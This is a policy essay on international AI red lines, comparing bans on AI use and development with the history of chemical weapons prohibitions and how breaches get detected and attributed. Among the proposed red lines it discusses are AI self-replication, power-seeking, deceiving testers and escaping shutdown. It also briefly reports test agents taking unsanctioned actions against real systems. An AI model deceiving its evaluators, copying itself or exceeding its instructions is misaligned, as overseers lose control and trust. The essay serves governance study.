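# Banning AI uses or banning AI development: which breaches can be seen

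## What AI red lines prohibit, and what it takes to see one broken

An AI red line is a prohibition on using AI systems in some way, on building certain systems, or on something a system does by itself. It allows no exceptions for individual cases, even if someone argues that the benefits outweigh the harm. The red lines in current debate are international, meaning that states would agree on them and hold one another to them. One would prohibit AI from deciding whether to launch nuclear weapons. Another would prohibit anyone from building a system that can copy itself without permission.

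AI red lines have a precedent in arms control, where states banned the use of chemical weapons in 1925 and their production only in 1993. The stage at which a ban applies greatly affects which breaches outsiders can see. Victims of a gas attack have every reason to report it, while production can be hidden inside a closed factory. Whether the same difference holds for AI is less obvious than it looks, and depends partly on how the drafters word each red line.

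### The main lists

In March 2024 a group of AI scientists, Chinese and American researchers among them, met in Beijing under the name International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) has five entries:

- No system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance.
- No system should take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence.
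- No system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction.
- No system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- No system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other four lines.

The red line on deception is meant to protect the others, which depend on evidence that becomes unreliable if a model can fool its testers. The scientists also asked governments to register models and training runs above certain thresholds, and they put the burden of proof on developers.

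The larger campaign is the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, launched around the United Nations General Assembly in September 2025. More than 300 prominent figures and 90 organisations have signed it. They ask governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026 on clear and verifiable red lines with robust enforcement. The organisers define red lines as bans on particular AI uses or behaviours that they consider too dangerous ever to allow.

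They give ten examples of red lines without endorsing any particular one. Six concern uses: handing nuclear launch authority to AI, lethal autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, AI that passes itself off as human, harms to children, and superhuman persuasion of large populations. The other four concern behaviours: cyberattacks, help with weapons of mass destruction, self-replication, and systems that nobody can shut down once they escape control.

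The campaign then held six workshops in five countries. The organisers report that the same six domains came up each time: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; offensive cyber capabilities; lethal autonomous weapons; mass manipulation; and children's safety. However, The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) lists seven domains for one of the workshops, which brought together 76 experts from 16 countries in London in December 2025. It adds human rights and autonomous control of critical infrastructure, and combines manipulation and children's safety into one domain.

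This convergence is easy to overstate. The organisers write that the domains surfaced independently, but one campaign convened all six workshops, and people who accept an invitation to discuss red lines probably have similar worries. Agreeing on a domain also does not mean agreeing on a rule. Two governments can both consider offensive cyber capabilities dangerous but disagree considerably about what they would promise not to do.

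### How far governments have come

The organisers had suggested meeting their deadline through either a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a joint statement by ministers launching them. At the start of December 2026, the closest governments had come to a common position was the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), a declaration from a meeting Emmanuel Macron hosted on 9 November. Its signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. According to Libnanews (2026), developers also undertake to disclose known risks and provide ways of interrupting their models, but the French communiqué includes no timetable or sanctions.

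France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed the Paris Call, along with ten AI companies, as Stanciuc reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not. The text sets no shared limits on risk, and CeSIA, which co-organised the red lines campaign, complained that it lacks force. The signatories promised some of the means of detecting dangerous models but did not specify which kinds of development or use are prohibited.

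Some prohibitions already exist, but they are piecemeal. In 2021, all 193 UNESCO member states adopted a recommendation against using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance, and the EU's AI Act bans certain uses within the Union. In November 2024, Xi Jinping publicly agreed with Joe Biden that AI should not control nuclear weapons, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute recounts in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*. Xi and Donald Trump reached an understanding on the issue in November 2026.

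National law offers less to build on than one might hope. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, went through the laws, guidance, strategies and draft bills of twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, and found 127 prohibitions relevant to general-purpose AI. One dealt with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none with offensive cyber capabilities. (They left out defence and national security instruments, so the count has no bearing on nuclear launch or autonomous weapons.)

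Of the 127 prohibitions Schwab and colleagues examined, 56 percent include nothing about who would notice a breach. Among the rest, over half leave the regulated party to monitor itself, and only 14 percent, or about eight prohibitions, name an outside monitor. Absolute bans, the kind closest to a red line, lack a detection mechanism more often than conditional ones, with 27 of 39 naming none. Schwab and colleagues recorded what the texts specify and did not measure how well anyone enforces them, so ordinary policing may catch some breaches anyway. But a drafter looking for a monitored AI prohibition to copy would have few to choose from.

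### Uses, behaviours and development

Most of the campaign literature sorts red lines into limits on uses and limits on behaviours. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, an article by members of its council on the future of AI, illustrates the difference with surveillance. Limiting how police may use AI to analyse video restricts a use, while a rule that an AI agent must never spy through a webcam, even when spying would help with a legitimate request, restricts a behaviour. The council members expect that penalties after the fact would normally be enough for breaches of use limits, as they are for other human conduct, but that behavioural limits may also need design requirements before anyone deploys the system.

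This distinction makes sense for an engineer but works less well for a treaty, because AI systems can't be parties to a treaty or be fined. Somebody has to owe the duty, and once a drafter names who, a behaviour line usually becomes a rule about what people may build or release. This has happened to all four behaviour examples in the Global Call. The self-replication example would prohibit "the development and deployment" of systems capable of replicating without authorisation, and the cyber example would prohibit the uncontrolled release of attack agents. Schwab and colleagues faced the same problem when they classified national rules. Legislatures overwhelmingly regulate what legal persons do, so nearly every prohibition would have fallen into the same category. The researchers instead sorted the prohibitions by target and found 90 on uses, 24 on capabilities and 13 on outcomes.

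Sorting AI red lines by who does what, and when, helps show which breaches outsiders can see. A use-based line prohibits something that people or states do with an AI system. A development-based line prohibits training or building a kind of system, even if no one uses it. A behaviour-based line prohibits something the system itself does, such as copying itself without authorisation, and does not specify which human is responsible.

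Small changes in wording move a red line from one group to another. Three of the five IDAIS entries are about what no system should "be able to" do, while the one on power-seeking is about actions. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, an account from the research organisation FAR.AI, treats all five as bans on developing such systems. That reading matters because a developer breaches a ban on an ability as soon as the ability exists, possibly before anyone at the company has tested for it, while a ban on an action is not breached until the system acts.

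Five proposed lines show how much depends on this.

The Global Call draws a use-based line on nuclear launch: states may not delegate launch authority to AI. The version from the London workshop would prohibit any AI system "having the capability to autonomously execute or trigger a nuclear launch", including one that a state has built but never switched on.

A red line against autonomous cyberattack can concern either use or behaviour, because an operator can order an intrusion, or an agent can exceed its instructions and carry one out. The victim might find much the same traces either way. Schwab and colleagues note that in July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute and two developers published accounts of agents that took unsanctioned action against real systems and people during capability tests; the institute counted nineteen such events in ten evaluation runs. Under IDAIS's wording, no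 system should have the ability to carry out autonomous cyberattacks, which would make the red line a limit on development.

The Global Call's red line on mass persuasion bans a use, but it includes a capability test. It applies to deployed systems that demonstrably persuade better than human experts and that somebody uses to manipulate large populations. Participants in London were prepared to drop the requirement of manipulative use and keep a system off the market once it had been shown to be capable of shifting beliefs at a scale that threatens the autonomy of many users. That would be a ban on release, which falls somewhere between a ban on development and a ban on use.

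Of the five red lines, only the one against training past a threshold applies purely to development. None of the Global Call's ten examples is a simple limit on training, although IDAIS wanted large training runs to be registered. Such a limit needs a measurable proxy for the danger. The usual candidate is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

A red line on self-replication is behaviour-based if it forbids an AI system from copying itself, and development-based if it forbids building a system that could. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, argues that this line should be easier to define than one against power-seeking, because replication involves identifiable actions and outcomes. That seems right for the act of copying but is much less clear for the ability to copy,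 which someone has to test for.

| Line | Breach, if the rule covers conduct | Breach, if the rule covers building or release |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear launch | A state hands the launch decision to AI | A state builds a system able to trigger a launch |
| Autonomous cyberattack | An agent attacks, with or without orders | A developer trains or releases an agent able to attack |
| Mass persuasion | An operator manipulates a population | A developer releases a system that persuades too well |
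| Training past a threshold | (none) | A training run passes the limit |
| Self-replication | A system makes an unauthorised copy | A developer builds a system able to copy itself |

### What outsiders would have to establish

Observability means how likely outsiders are to notice a breach, recognise it as one and learn who committed it, and how soon they do so. A breach may be easy to observe in some of these respects but not others, and this happens more often than the word "verifiable" implies.

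A breach can be noticed only if it leaves some trace outside the organisation that broke the rule and someone is in a position to find it. Schwab and colleagues point out an advantage of capability bans, which is that a developer can test for a capability before release, whereas a breach of a use ban can't be caught until someone misuses a system. They are right, but the test happens inside the company, and an early warning that only the developer receives does little to help a rival state. Outside evaluators do examine frontier models before release, but under voluntary arrangements, and they report inconsistent access and having days rather than weeks for the work.

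An outsider may see an event without recognising that it broke a rule. Participants in London raised this problem about military AI. If a human officer must approve every recommendation a system makes, an observer could watch the whole procedure and still be unable to tell whether the officer exercises judgement or "rubber-stamps" the recommendations. Similarly, a shift in public opinion is easy to measure but hard to trace to prohibited persuasion. The participants expected disputes over what counts as material manipulation and over proof that an AI system caused a given harm.

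Better definitions help to some extent. The OECD post proposes that experts fix one boundary where conduct is clearly acceptable and another where it clearly isn't, then narrow the grey area between them case by case. Whatever grey area remains leads to missed breaches and false accusations. The World Economic Forum's council members want red lines to be clear (both well-defined and measurable), obviously justified and universal. These are good criteria, but a red line could meet all three and outsiders could still have no way to measure whether it had been crossed.

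Attribution, or establishing who is responsible, should be easiest where the breach needs a large fixed site with an owner, and hardest where it travels over networks. Behaviour-based lines add a further step. If investigators find an unauthorised copy of a model running on rented servers, they may be able to identify the model but still not know whether its developer was careless, a customer set it running, or a thief had stolen it.

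Timing also matters. Evidence of a prohibited training run is far more useful in the run's second week than after the developer has finished the model. Harm from manipulation can appear slowly, and participants in London worried that demands for quantifiable evidence would prevent anyone from ever acting on that harm.

### When the prospect of discovery deters

Noticing a breach does not by itself discourage one. What matters to a government or company thinking about breaking a rule is the punishment it expects, and economists usually write this as a product of chances. Let *G* be the gain from the breach. Let *d* be the chance that outsiders detect it (which here includes recognising it), *a* the chance that they attribute it once detected, *r* the chance that anyone responds once they know who did it, and *C* the cost that the response imposes. The threat deters when

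*G* < *d* × *a* × *r* × *C*

Because the terms multiply, a high value for one can't make up for a very low value for another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a conspicuous breach is detected 90 percent of the time, investigators identify the culprit in half of those cases, and other states punish an identified culprit one time in five. The expected punishment is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.09 of *C*. If a well-hidden breach is detected only 20 percent of the time, but attribution and punishment then each have a 90 percent chance, the expected punishment is 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.162 of *C*, almost twice as much. If *C* is 100, a breach worth 12 to the culprit outweighs the expected punishment in the conspicuous case (9) but not in the hidden one (16.2).

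Perfect detection would barely strengthen the deterrent for the conspicuous line, since raising *d* from 0.9 to 1 lifts the expected punishment only from 0.09 to 0.10. Raising the chance of a response from 0.2 to 0.36 would make the expected punishment equal to the hidden line's. Detection is the priority for the hidden line, where doubling it to 40 percent doubles the deterrent. Better detection is therefore sometimes the wrong thing to spend money on.

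The formula leaves out false alarms, which are unfair and also weaken deterrence, because a state that expects punishment even when it complies has less to lose by cheating. If *f* is the chance that a compliant state suffers the same penalty, the threat deters only when *G* is below (*d* × *a* × *r* − *f*) × *C*. With *f* at 0.05, the multiplier on *C* falls from 0.09 to 0.04 for the conspicuous line and from 0.162 to 0.112 for the hidden one. A detection method that catches more breaches but also produces more false accusations may therefore not improve deterrence.

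Behaviour-based lines need another adjustment, since nobody may have chosen the breach. A system that copies itself does not weigh up sanctions, but its developer chose earlier how much to spend on precautions. Suppose skipping a safeguard raises the chance of an unauthorised copy by five percentage points. Even with the better numbers above, the developer's expected penalty for skipping it is 0.05 × 0.162, or about 0.8 percent of *C*. A developer who cares only about the penalty would skip any safeguard that costs more than that. This is a decent argument for requiring the safeguard directly and checking for it.

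I would treat all of this as a way of organising the question rather than a model of how governments decide. The chances of detection (*d*) and response (*r*) are not independent. Public and convincing evidence tends to make a response more likely, so better detection can raise both. Leaders also misjudge their odds, and nobody has measured *r* for a hypothetical AI treaty.

The product also leaves out time. Detecting a breach, attributing it and agreeing on a response must together take less time than the breach needs to succeed or do its harm. Suppose these steps take four, two and six weeks. The total of twelve weeks is short enough to interrupt a six-month training run, but far too long to stop an intrusion that does its damage over a weekend. It may also be too long to stop a breakout, where a state prepares lawfully for years and then moves to the prohibited act in days.

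Late punishment can still deter violators who expect to face it, as it does with most crime. It fails to deter when a successful breach would put the violator beyond punishment, for example by giving it a decisive military advantage, and it cannot undo irreversible harm. According to the OECD post, liability, fines and even criminal penalties cannot deter behaviours that permanently end human control. For red lines against either kind of breach, outsiders need evidence of the preparations while the breach can still be prevented.

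## The ban on using chemical weapons

Poison gas provides the longest record of a ban on use. For seven decades after the 1925 ban, no permanent inspectorate checked whether states complied. Breaches came to light because victims, doctors, journalists or rival governments noticed them.

### What the Geneva Protocol forbade

Delegates signed the Geneva Protocol on 17 June 1925, and it took effect on 8 February 1928. Its parties accept a ban on "the use in war of asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases", extend it to bacteriological warfare and agree to be bound "as between themselves". A state could go on developing, producing and stockpiling gas without breaking the protocol, which contains no verification mechanism, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit, notes in *Geneva Protocol*.

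Delegates banned only the use of chemical weapons largely because they saw no workable way to control production. Zanders (2026), in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, traces the argument back to 1920, when military advisers told the League of Nations that limits on peacetime production would not keep gas off the battlefield. René Viviani, a French delegate, thought nobody could prevent the use of gas without preventing its manufacture, but that this would be harder than preventing the manufacture of guns and ammunition. Many war gases had ordinary commercial uses. At the 1925 conference, the United States proposed a ban on trading gas, but countries without a chemical industry objected that they would be unable to respond to a rival that had one, so the conference settled on a ban on use, which everyone could accept.

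Zanders explains that the phrase "as between themselves" made the Protocol a contract. A party could reply with gas if an enemy used it first, and it had no obligations under the Protocol to an enemy that had not joined, to a colony or to insurgents. Many governments, including France in May 1926, spelled this out in reservations when they ratified. NTI describes the result as a no-first-use agreement.

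The treaty provided no inspectors and no court, so the main penalty for using gas was that the enemy would use it back. Legal stockpiles therefore helped enforce the ban, because the enemy could retaliate only if it had gas. Under the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, which also bans production, each party promises never to use chemical weapons under any circumstances, even in retaliation.

### Ethiopia, China and Yemen

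Italy invaded Ethiopia in October 1935. Both countries belonged to the Geneva Protocol, and Italy had ratified it without reservations. *The use of chemical weapons in the 1935–36 Italo-Ethiopian War* (Grip and Hart, 2009) reproduces the Ethiopian government's list of attacks, which begins on 22 December 1935. Emperor Haile Selassie telegraphed the League of Nations about the attacks eight days later. The main agent was sulphur mustard, which blisters skin, and most Ethiopian soldiers fought barefoot or in sandals.

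Many foreigners saw the effects of the gas. Red Cross doctors described the smell and the wounds, and European military observers sent reports home. A British Red Cross captain said his unit alone had treated 3,000 gas cases in March 1936, about 60 of them fatal, according to Time's *Dew of Death*.

By the end of that month the House of Lords was debating what to do. Viscount Cecil argued that the order to use mustard gas must have come from Rome, because somebody had to manufacture the gas, put it in suitable containers and ship it to East Africa (Hansard, 1936, the record of parliamentary debates). He contrasted this with a bomb on a hospital, which might be a mistake or the work of one ferocious officer.

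Cecil was right. Italy claimed that it used gas in retaliation for Ethiopian atrocities and the use of dumdum bullets. But *Force versus law* (1998), a history of the Red Cross's conduct in the war, finds that Mussolini authorised gas on 27 October 1935 and did not cite the enemy's methods until 28 December.

None of this helped Ethiopia. Anthony Eden, the British foreign secretary, raised the gas attacks at a League committee on 8 April 1936. The Press Association's *Geneva Committee* reported the meeting as a clash between Britain and France. Grip and Hart point out that both countries saw Italy as a possible ally against Germany. The League had imposed limited economic sanctions over the invasion itself and dropped them that July. Most of its members later recognised the conquest, according to the Library of Congress. The International Committee of the Red Cross had its own delegates'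 reports but kept quiet in public. Its president told colleagues in July that they had been silent because they did not know the truth. In 1996, Italy officially admitted that it had used gas.

Japan got away with even more. According to Wakabayashi's *Research Notes on Japanese Poison Gas Warfare in China*, its army secretly began making gas in 1929 on an island in Hiroshima prefecture. Army documents show Japanese units using it in China from July 1937, and China complained to the League the same year. The Otago Daily Times' *Use of Poison Gas* (1938) reported that the League Council met in secret for three hours in May 1938 and agreed to warn Japan, whose spokesman denied everything the next day. Japan had signed the Protocol but did not ratify it until 1970. The subject came up briefly at the Tokyo war crimes trials, but nobody was held accountable.

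Egypt's use of gas in Yemen took longer to establish. Egypt had joined the Protocol in 1928 and intervened on the republican side of Yemen's civil war in 1962. Newspapers reported gas bombs in July 1963. That October, the British foreign secretary told Parliament that the UN Secretary-General had received no evidence for the allegations (Hansard, 1963). The fighting was remote and the early attacks were apparently small, so an observer who wanted to doubt the reports could do so honestly.

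By 1967 the use of gas in Yemen was much harder to doubt. NTI's *Egyptian CW Attacks on Yemen* lists a raid on the village of Kitaf on 5 January that reportedly killed 140 people. Red Cross doctors reached another village, Gahar, within five days of a raid on 10 May. Inhabitants told them that gas had killed 75 people, and an American magazine printed the doctors' report under the title *How Nasser Used Poison Gas* (1967). The Red Cross, which had kept silent in 1936, twice publicly condemned the use of gas. It was hard to suspect anyone but the Egyptian side, since the villagers were royalists and only their enemies had bombers.

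The political response was still weak. President Kennedy's administration had known about the earlier attacks and responded only with restrained diplomacy, according to the Weatherhead Center's *Forgotten Gas Attacks in Yemen Haunt Syria Crisis*. In 1967 Saudi Arabia asked the Secretary-General to intervene and Egypt said it would accept a UN investigation, but the UN never held one. Egypt also had some legal cover because the Protocol did not clearly apply to civil wars.

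### Iraq's war on Iran and the Kurds

Iraq began using mustard gas against Iranian troops in 1983, and Iran complained to the United Nations that autumn. In March 1984 the Secretary-General sent specialists to Iran, where they examined patients and unexploded bombs. They reported within the month that mustard gas and the nerve agent tabun had been used, but they did not say who had used them. The Security Council condemned the attacks without naming Iraq.

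The Council first blamed Iraq by name in March 1986, after another team of specialists had unanimously concluded that Iraqi forces were responsible. It did so only in a statement by its president, which imposed no sanctions. The UN had established the facts within months, but its members took more than two years to name Iraq, which kept using gas until the war ended in 1988. Iran was isolated, and both superpowers preferred that it not win.

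On 16 March 1988 Iraqi aircraft attacked Halabja, a Kurdish town inside Iraq that Iranian troops and Kurdish fighters had just taken. An estimated 5,000 people died. Iran brought in foreign journalists within days, and their photographs of bodies in the streets left no doubt that gas had been used, but a little more room for argument about who had dropped it. As The Trench's *Allegations of Iranian Use of Chemical Weapons in the 1980–88 Gulf War* recounts, American sources soon began hinting that Iran might have killed most of the victims, though observers now widely accept that Iraq alone was responsible. That May the Security Council condemned the use of chemical weapons in the war, again without naming who had used them.

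The UN Security Council condemned the use of chemical weapons again on 26 August 1988. The day before, Iraqi planes had bombed Birjinni, a Kurdish village of about 30 houses. Witnesses described black and then yellowish smoke and a smell like rotten garlic, followed by blistered skin and difficulty breathing. At least four people died. The survivors fled, and soldiers came a few days later and buried two of the bodies.

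Birjinni would probably have remained one of many disputed stories if a forensic team from Physicians for Human Rights and Human Rights Watch had not reached it on 10 June 1992. The team found four bomb craters in a line about 700 metres from the village and took three samples from each. Chemists at Porton Down, the British defence laboratory, opened the package of samples in February 1993. Human Rights Watch's *Scientific First* (1993) reports that the six samples from two of the craters contained mustard gas or its breakdown products. The six from the other two contained isopropyl methylphosphonic acid, which forms when the nerve agent sarin breaks down in water and which the chemists regarded as a unique sign of sarin.

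The laboratory described this as detection more than four years after the attack. The analysis did take place then, but the samples were collected after three years and nine months. To the chemists' knowledge, this was the first time anyone had confirmed a suspected nerve agent attack from residues in the environment.

A separate group collected sixteen soil samples elsewhere in Iraqi Kurdistan in August and September 1992, some from places with reported attacks and some from clean control sites, and sent them to the same laboratory. New Scientist's *Nature breaks up Iraqi toxic trail* (1993) reported that the attacked areas were by then free of all traces of chemical weapons. Where each group dug probably explains much of the difference. The Birjinni team sampled the inside of craters, while *Long term hazards of chemical weapon agents*, which describes the other survey, mentions agricultural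 land and the edges of a crater. Porton Down warned that residues last this long only where the initial contamination was high.

Soil chemistry also cannot identify who flew the plane. The residues showed that sarin and mustard had reached Birjinni, but the case against Iraq also needed the witnesses and the stocks of both agents that UN inspectors had found in the country. The samples had travelled in a team member's luggage and by courier, so Human Rights Watch published a dated log of everyone who had held them. Without the log, a government determined to deny the attack could have claimed that someone had tampered with the samples.

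### Ghouta and Ukraine

Rockets filled with sarin struck Ghouta, a group of suburbs outside Damascus, early on 21 August 2013. Videos of dying people were online within hours. UN inspectors were already in Damascus to investigate earlier allegations, and they reached the area five days after the attack. They reported on 16 September that they had found clear evidence of sarin delivered by surface-to-surface rockets. Their mandate did not allow them to assign blame, but they published the angles at which some rockets had landed. Outside analysts used these angles to trace flight paths back towards government-held territory. The United States, Britain and France blamed the Syrian government, while Syria and Russia blamed the rebels.

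Unusually, this case drew a response. The United States threatened air strikes, and within weeks Syria agreed to a US–Russian plan under which it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and surrendered about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals. But international investigators later attributed chlorine attacks in 2014 and 2015, and a sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in 2017, to the Syrian government.

The recent evidence from Ukraine concerns a weaker agent, CS, a tear gas that police may legally use but that the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids as a method of warfare. Ukraine accuses Russian forces of dropping it on trenches to drive soldiers into the open, where they can be shot. In May 2024 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the Convention, considered the allegations against both sides insufficiently substantiated. That November, the OPCW (2024)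 reported the first confirmed samples, from an incident on 20 September 2024 near the village of Illinka. Two laboratories, working separately, had found CS in a grenade and in the soil beside it. A second OPCW report (2025) covered three incidents from October 2024, and a third report, in June 2025, found CS in seven more samples.

These reports confirmed the chemical but did not identify who used it. The first did "not seek to identify the source", a limit that The Moscow Times' *Chemical Weapons Watchdog Says Banned Gas Found in Ukraine Samples* (2024) noted and others missed. Chemistry World's headline, *OPCW confirms Russia likely used riot control agent CS gas in Ukraine*, attributed to the OPCW a finding it had not made.

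On 17 November 2026, almost 26 months after the attack, a Ukrainian investigation assisted by the OPCW concluded that a Russian drone had dropped the Illinka grenade. *Investigation concludes Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops* (Quell, 2026) reports that the investigators relied partly on a video from a pro-Russian Telegram channel, and that this was the first inquiry to connect the confirmed samples to the Russian military. It is still one belligerent's finding about the other. *Russia says OPCW smear campaign against it has no basis* (TASS) reports that Russia denies using chemical weapons and accuses Ukraine of using them.

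Ukraine has counted 14,189 incidents of alleged Russian chemical weapons use since February 2023, and 3,664 soldiers who sought medical care (UA.News, 2026, *Rosja użyła broni chemicznej na froncie ponad 14 tysięcy razy*). Independent laboratories have examined samples from only a handful of these incidents. The United States and Britain have gone further than the OPCW by accusing Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent used in the First World War, and both imposed sanctions over chemical weapons in 2024.

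The diplomatic consequences for Russia have been real but small. On 24 November 2026, it failed to win a seat on the OPCW's Executive Council for the fourth time in a row, with 46 votes against 117 for Poland and 111 for Estonia. The next day, 34 countries and the EU called on Russia to stop and asked the OPCW to identify the perpetrators, as The Straits Times' *Dozens of countries call on Russia* reported.

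### The yellow rain accusation

Governments have also reported chemical attacks that probably never happened. In September 1981 Alexander Haig, the US secretary of state, accused the Soviet Union and its allies of spreading fungal poisons called trichothecene mycotoxins in Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan. Hmong refugees from Laos had described aircraft releasing a yellow rain that made people bleed, vomit and die. The physical evidence Haig cited was a leaf and stem from Cambodia, in which an American laboratory had found the toxins.

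Scientists outside the government then examined the yellow spots and found that they were full of pollen. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, the bee specialist Thomas Seeley and several colleagues argued in *Scientific American* in 1985 that the spots were honeybee droppings. The pollen grains were hollow, as they are after a bee has digested the protein inside, and came from plants that grow in the region. Wild Asian honeybees leave the nest in large numbers to defecate, and some of the researchers were caught in one of these yellow showers in Thailand.

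The rest of the case weakened too. In a 1987 *Foreign Policy* article based on declassified US records, Julian Robinson, Jeanne Guillemin and Meselson reported that government laboratories had mostly failed to find the toxins in further samples, and that an American team sent to re-interview refugees could not corroborate the earlier accounts. Rebecca Katz and Burton Singer still defended part of the accusation in 2007, arguing that the testimony fits attacks of some kind. The United States has never withdrawn the charge. Bee droppings can't explain why people died, though disease and conventional weapons were killing many Hmong at the time.

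Even so, Haig's evidence seems too weak to justify a public accusation against a nuclear power. In the Illinka case, the OPCW documented who had held the samples, and two laboratories had to reach the same result independently. Such precautions take weeks or months, which is less than the years it took to discredit Haig's accusation.

### Why armies held back in Europe

The best evidence that the ban worked is the Second World War. Germany, Britain and the Soviet Union all had chemical weapons, and none made significant use of them on European battlefields. Germany murdered enormous numbers of people with gas in its extermination camps, so the restraint applied only to combat between armies. If visibility produces restraint, it should have done so here, because an army equipped with masks and detectors would notice a gas attack within an hour. Scholars have offered several explanations for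 the restraint, and they give visibility quite different roles.

Thomas Schelling, the economist and strategist, treated limits on gas as a coordination problem in *Arms and Influence* (1966). Enemies at war can rarely negotiate limits, so they need ones that both will recognise without discussion. A rule allowing "some gas" would leave open how much, where and against whom, whereas "no gas" is simple and a single shell breaks it. Visibility matters in this account because each side must be able to tell that the other is still observing the limit. Tear gas can blur the line, because a commander who would never order sarin can tell himself that a riot-control grenade is different.

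Even when a line is simple, states need a reason not to cross it, and the obvious one is fear of retaliation. Roosevelt threatened Japan with "retaliation in kind and in full measure" if it kept using gas against China or any other ally (*Statement by President Roosevelt on June 5, 1942*). German leaders had nerve agents but seem to have been deterred partly because they reportedly believed, wrongly, that the Allies had them too.

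In July 1940 Hirohito approved a request to let his commander in southern China use poison gas. In July 1941, when the army moved into southern French Indochina, the army's chief of staff explicitly forbade gas. *Legacies of Japan's Biochemical Warfare* (2005), a post on the blog Far Outliers that reproduces this history, gives the likely reason as fear that Western nations could retaliate in kind. That motive is an inference, but the two orders are close to a controlled comparison, because the army and its weapons were the same, its treaty obligations were much the same, and the clearest difference was whom the gas might be used against.

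Jeffrey Legro found fear of retaliation an inadequate explanation for why Britain and Germany refrained from gas warfare in the Second World War. In *Cooperation Under Fire* (1995), he compared gas with two other kinds of warfare that both countries had hoped to limit, submarine attacks on merchant ships and the bombing of cities. Breaches were just as visible in those cases and also invited retaliation, yet restraint collapsed in both. Legro argues that armed forces prepare for the kind of war their own culture values. Submarine and bomber doctrines called for escalation, while most army officers regarded gas as a nuisance that slowed an advance. They neglected it, found themselves unready to use it on a large scale, and advised against it. If he is right, the visibility of breaches had little to do with the restraint on gas.

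Richard Price, in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997), asks why officers regarded gas that way when they accepted high explosives, which also kill horribly. He argues that decades of public condemnation, including the treaties, had marked gas as something civilised states did not use against one another. This stigma helped to keep armies unprepared, so the taboo may partly explain the unreadiness that Legro found. Price also thinks the taboo protected only people whom the great powers counted as civilised, which excluded Ethiopians.

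In July 1944, with German flying bombs hitting London, Churchill asked his military staff for a cold-blooded assessment of using gas on Germany and told them to set morality aside. They replied that gas would not be decisive and would invite retaliation against British cities. Churchill was unconvinced, but complained that he could not take on "the parsons and the warriors at the same time". The staff's answer is evidence that fear of retaliation and doubts about gas's military value both helped prevent its use, and Churchill clearly thought that moral opposition still mattered.

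Fear of retaliation alone does not explain why the United States refrained from using gas in the Pacific war. By 1945 Japan had little ability to answer a gas attack, and the United States had not ratified the Protocol, yet it did not use gas against the garrison on Iwo Jima. Roosevelt had publicly promised in 1943 never to use it first. Military reluctance or worry about Allied troops and civilians elsewhere might explain the restraint.

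These explanations are difficult to separate because they all predict the same outcome in Europe, and the Second World War is a single case. The threat of retaliation was probably the main restraint where retaliation was possible, and both sides knew when retaliation would follow because the line was simple. Both mechanisms needed breaches to be visible, but visibility was useful because the army that saw the gas could respond to it.

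### Victims who could not retaliate

The victims in Ethiopia, China, Yemen and the Kurdish villages could not retaliate with chemical weapons, and Iran also had little capacity to do so when Iraq first attacked it. In each case those attacked knew at once what had happened, and the outside world usually learned within days or months. The attacker's identity was seldom in doubt. Yet Italy kept using gas for four months after Haile Selassie's first telegram, and Iraq for four years after the first UN mission. Attacks were almost certain to be detected, but there was almost no chance of a response to deter them.

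Victims in this position depended on third parties, who had their own reasons not to act. Britain and France wanted Italy's help against Germany, and the United States and the Soviet Union did not want Iran to win its war with Iraq. Better evidence would not have changed those interests much, and asking for more of it sometimes gave governments a respectable excuse to delay. Roosevelt did threaten Japan with retaliation for using chemical weapons against China, but only after the United States was itself at war with Japan, five years after China first complained.

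Records of breaches did have effects, though too late for the victims. Zanders credits the Protocol with providing the legal basis for the UN Secretary-General's mechanism for investigating chemical attacks, set up in 1987 during the Iran–Iraq War, and the language that made using gas a war crime under the International Criminal Court's 1998 statute. Exposure also did some harm even to governments that kept using gas, or they would not have bothered to deny it. Nobody can count the attacks that leaders rejected because they expected to be caught.

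The known cases are also a biased sample, because historians can study only the gas attacks that somebody noticed. Small attacks in remote places may have left no evidence except stories, as the one at Birjinni nearly did. The record therefore probably makes gas attacks look easier to detect than they are. Detection is still not enough, because the attacks that everyone knew about went unpunished.

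## Hidden chemical production

A gas attack usually leaves survivors who can describe it, but a factory that makes the gas may look like a pesticide or medicine plant, and most of the people who know what it makes work for the government that wants it hidden. Germany, Iraq, Libya, the Soviet Union and Syria each hid all or part of a chemical weapons programme, for periods ranging from about two years to more than twenty. Military defeats, defectors and revolutions did more to expose them than inspectors did.

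### Production before the ban

In December 1936 Gerhard Schrader, a chemist at the German company IG Farben, was looking for new insecticides when he made tabun, the first nerve agent. Nerve agents disable an enzyme that muscles need in order to relax, and a small dose can stop a person breathing within minutes. From 1942 an IG Farben subsidiary made tabun at Dyhernfurth, in what is now south-western Poland. The plant had produced about 12,000 tonnes by early 1945, when the Soviet advance forced the Germans to abandon it.

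The Allies had no nerve agents and did not realise that Germany did. They found out in April 1945, after British troops captured shells with an unfamiliar filling and chemists identified it. Britain had received a good warning from a German chemist its forces captured in Tunisia in May 1943. He described the new agent to his interrogators, but Britain's chemical weapons specialists did not take the report seriously.

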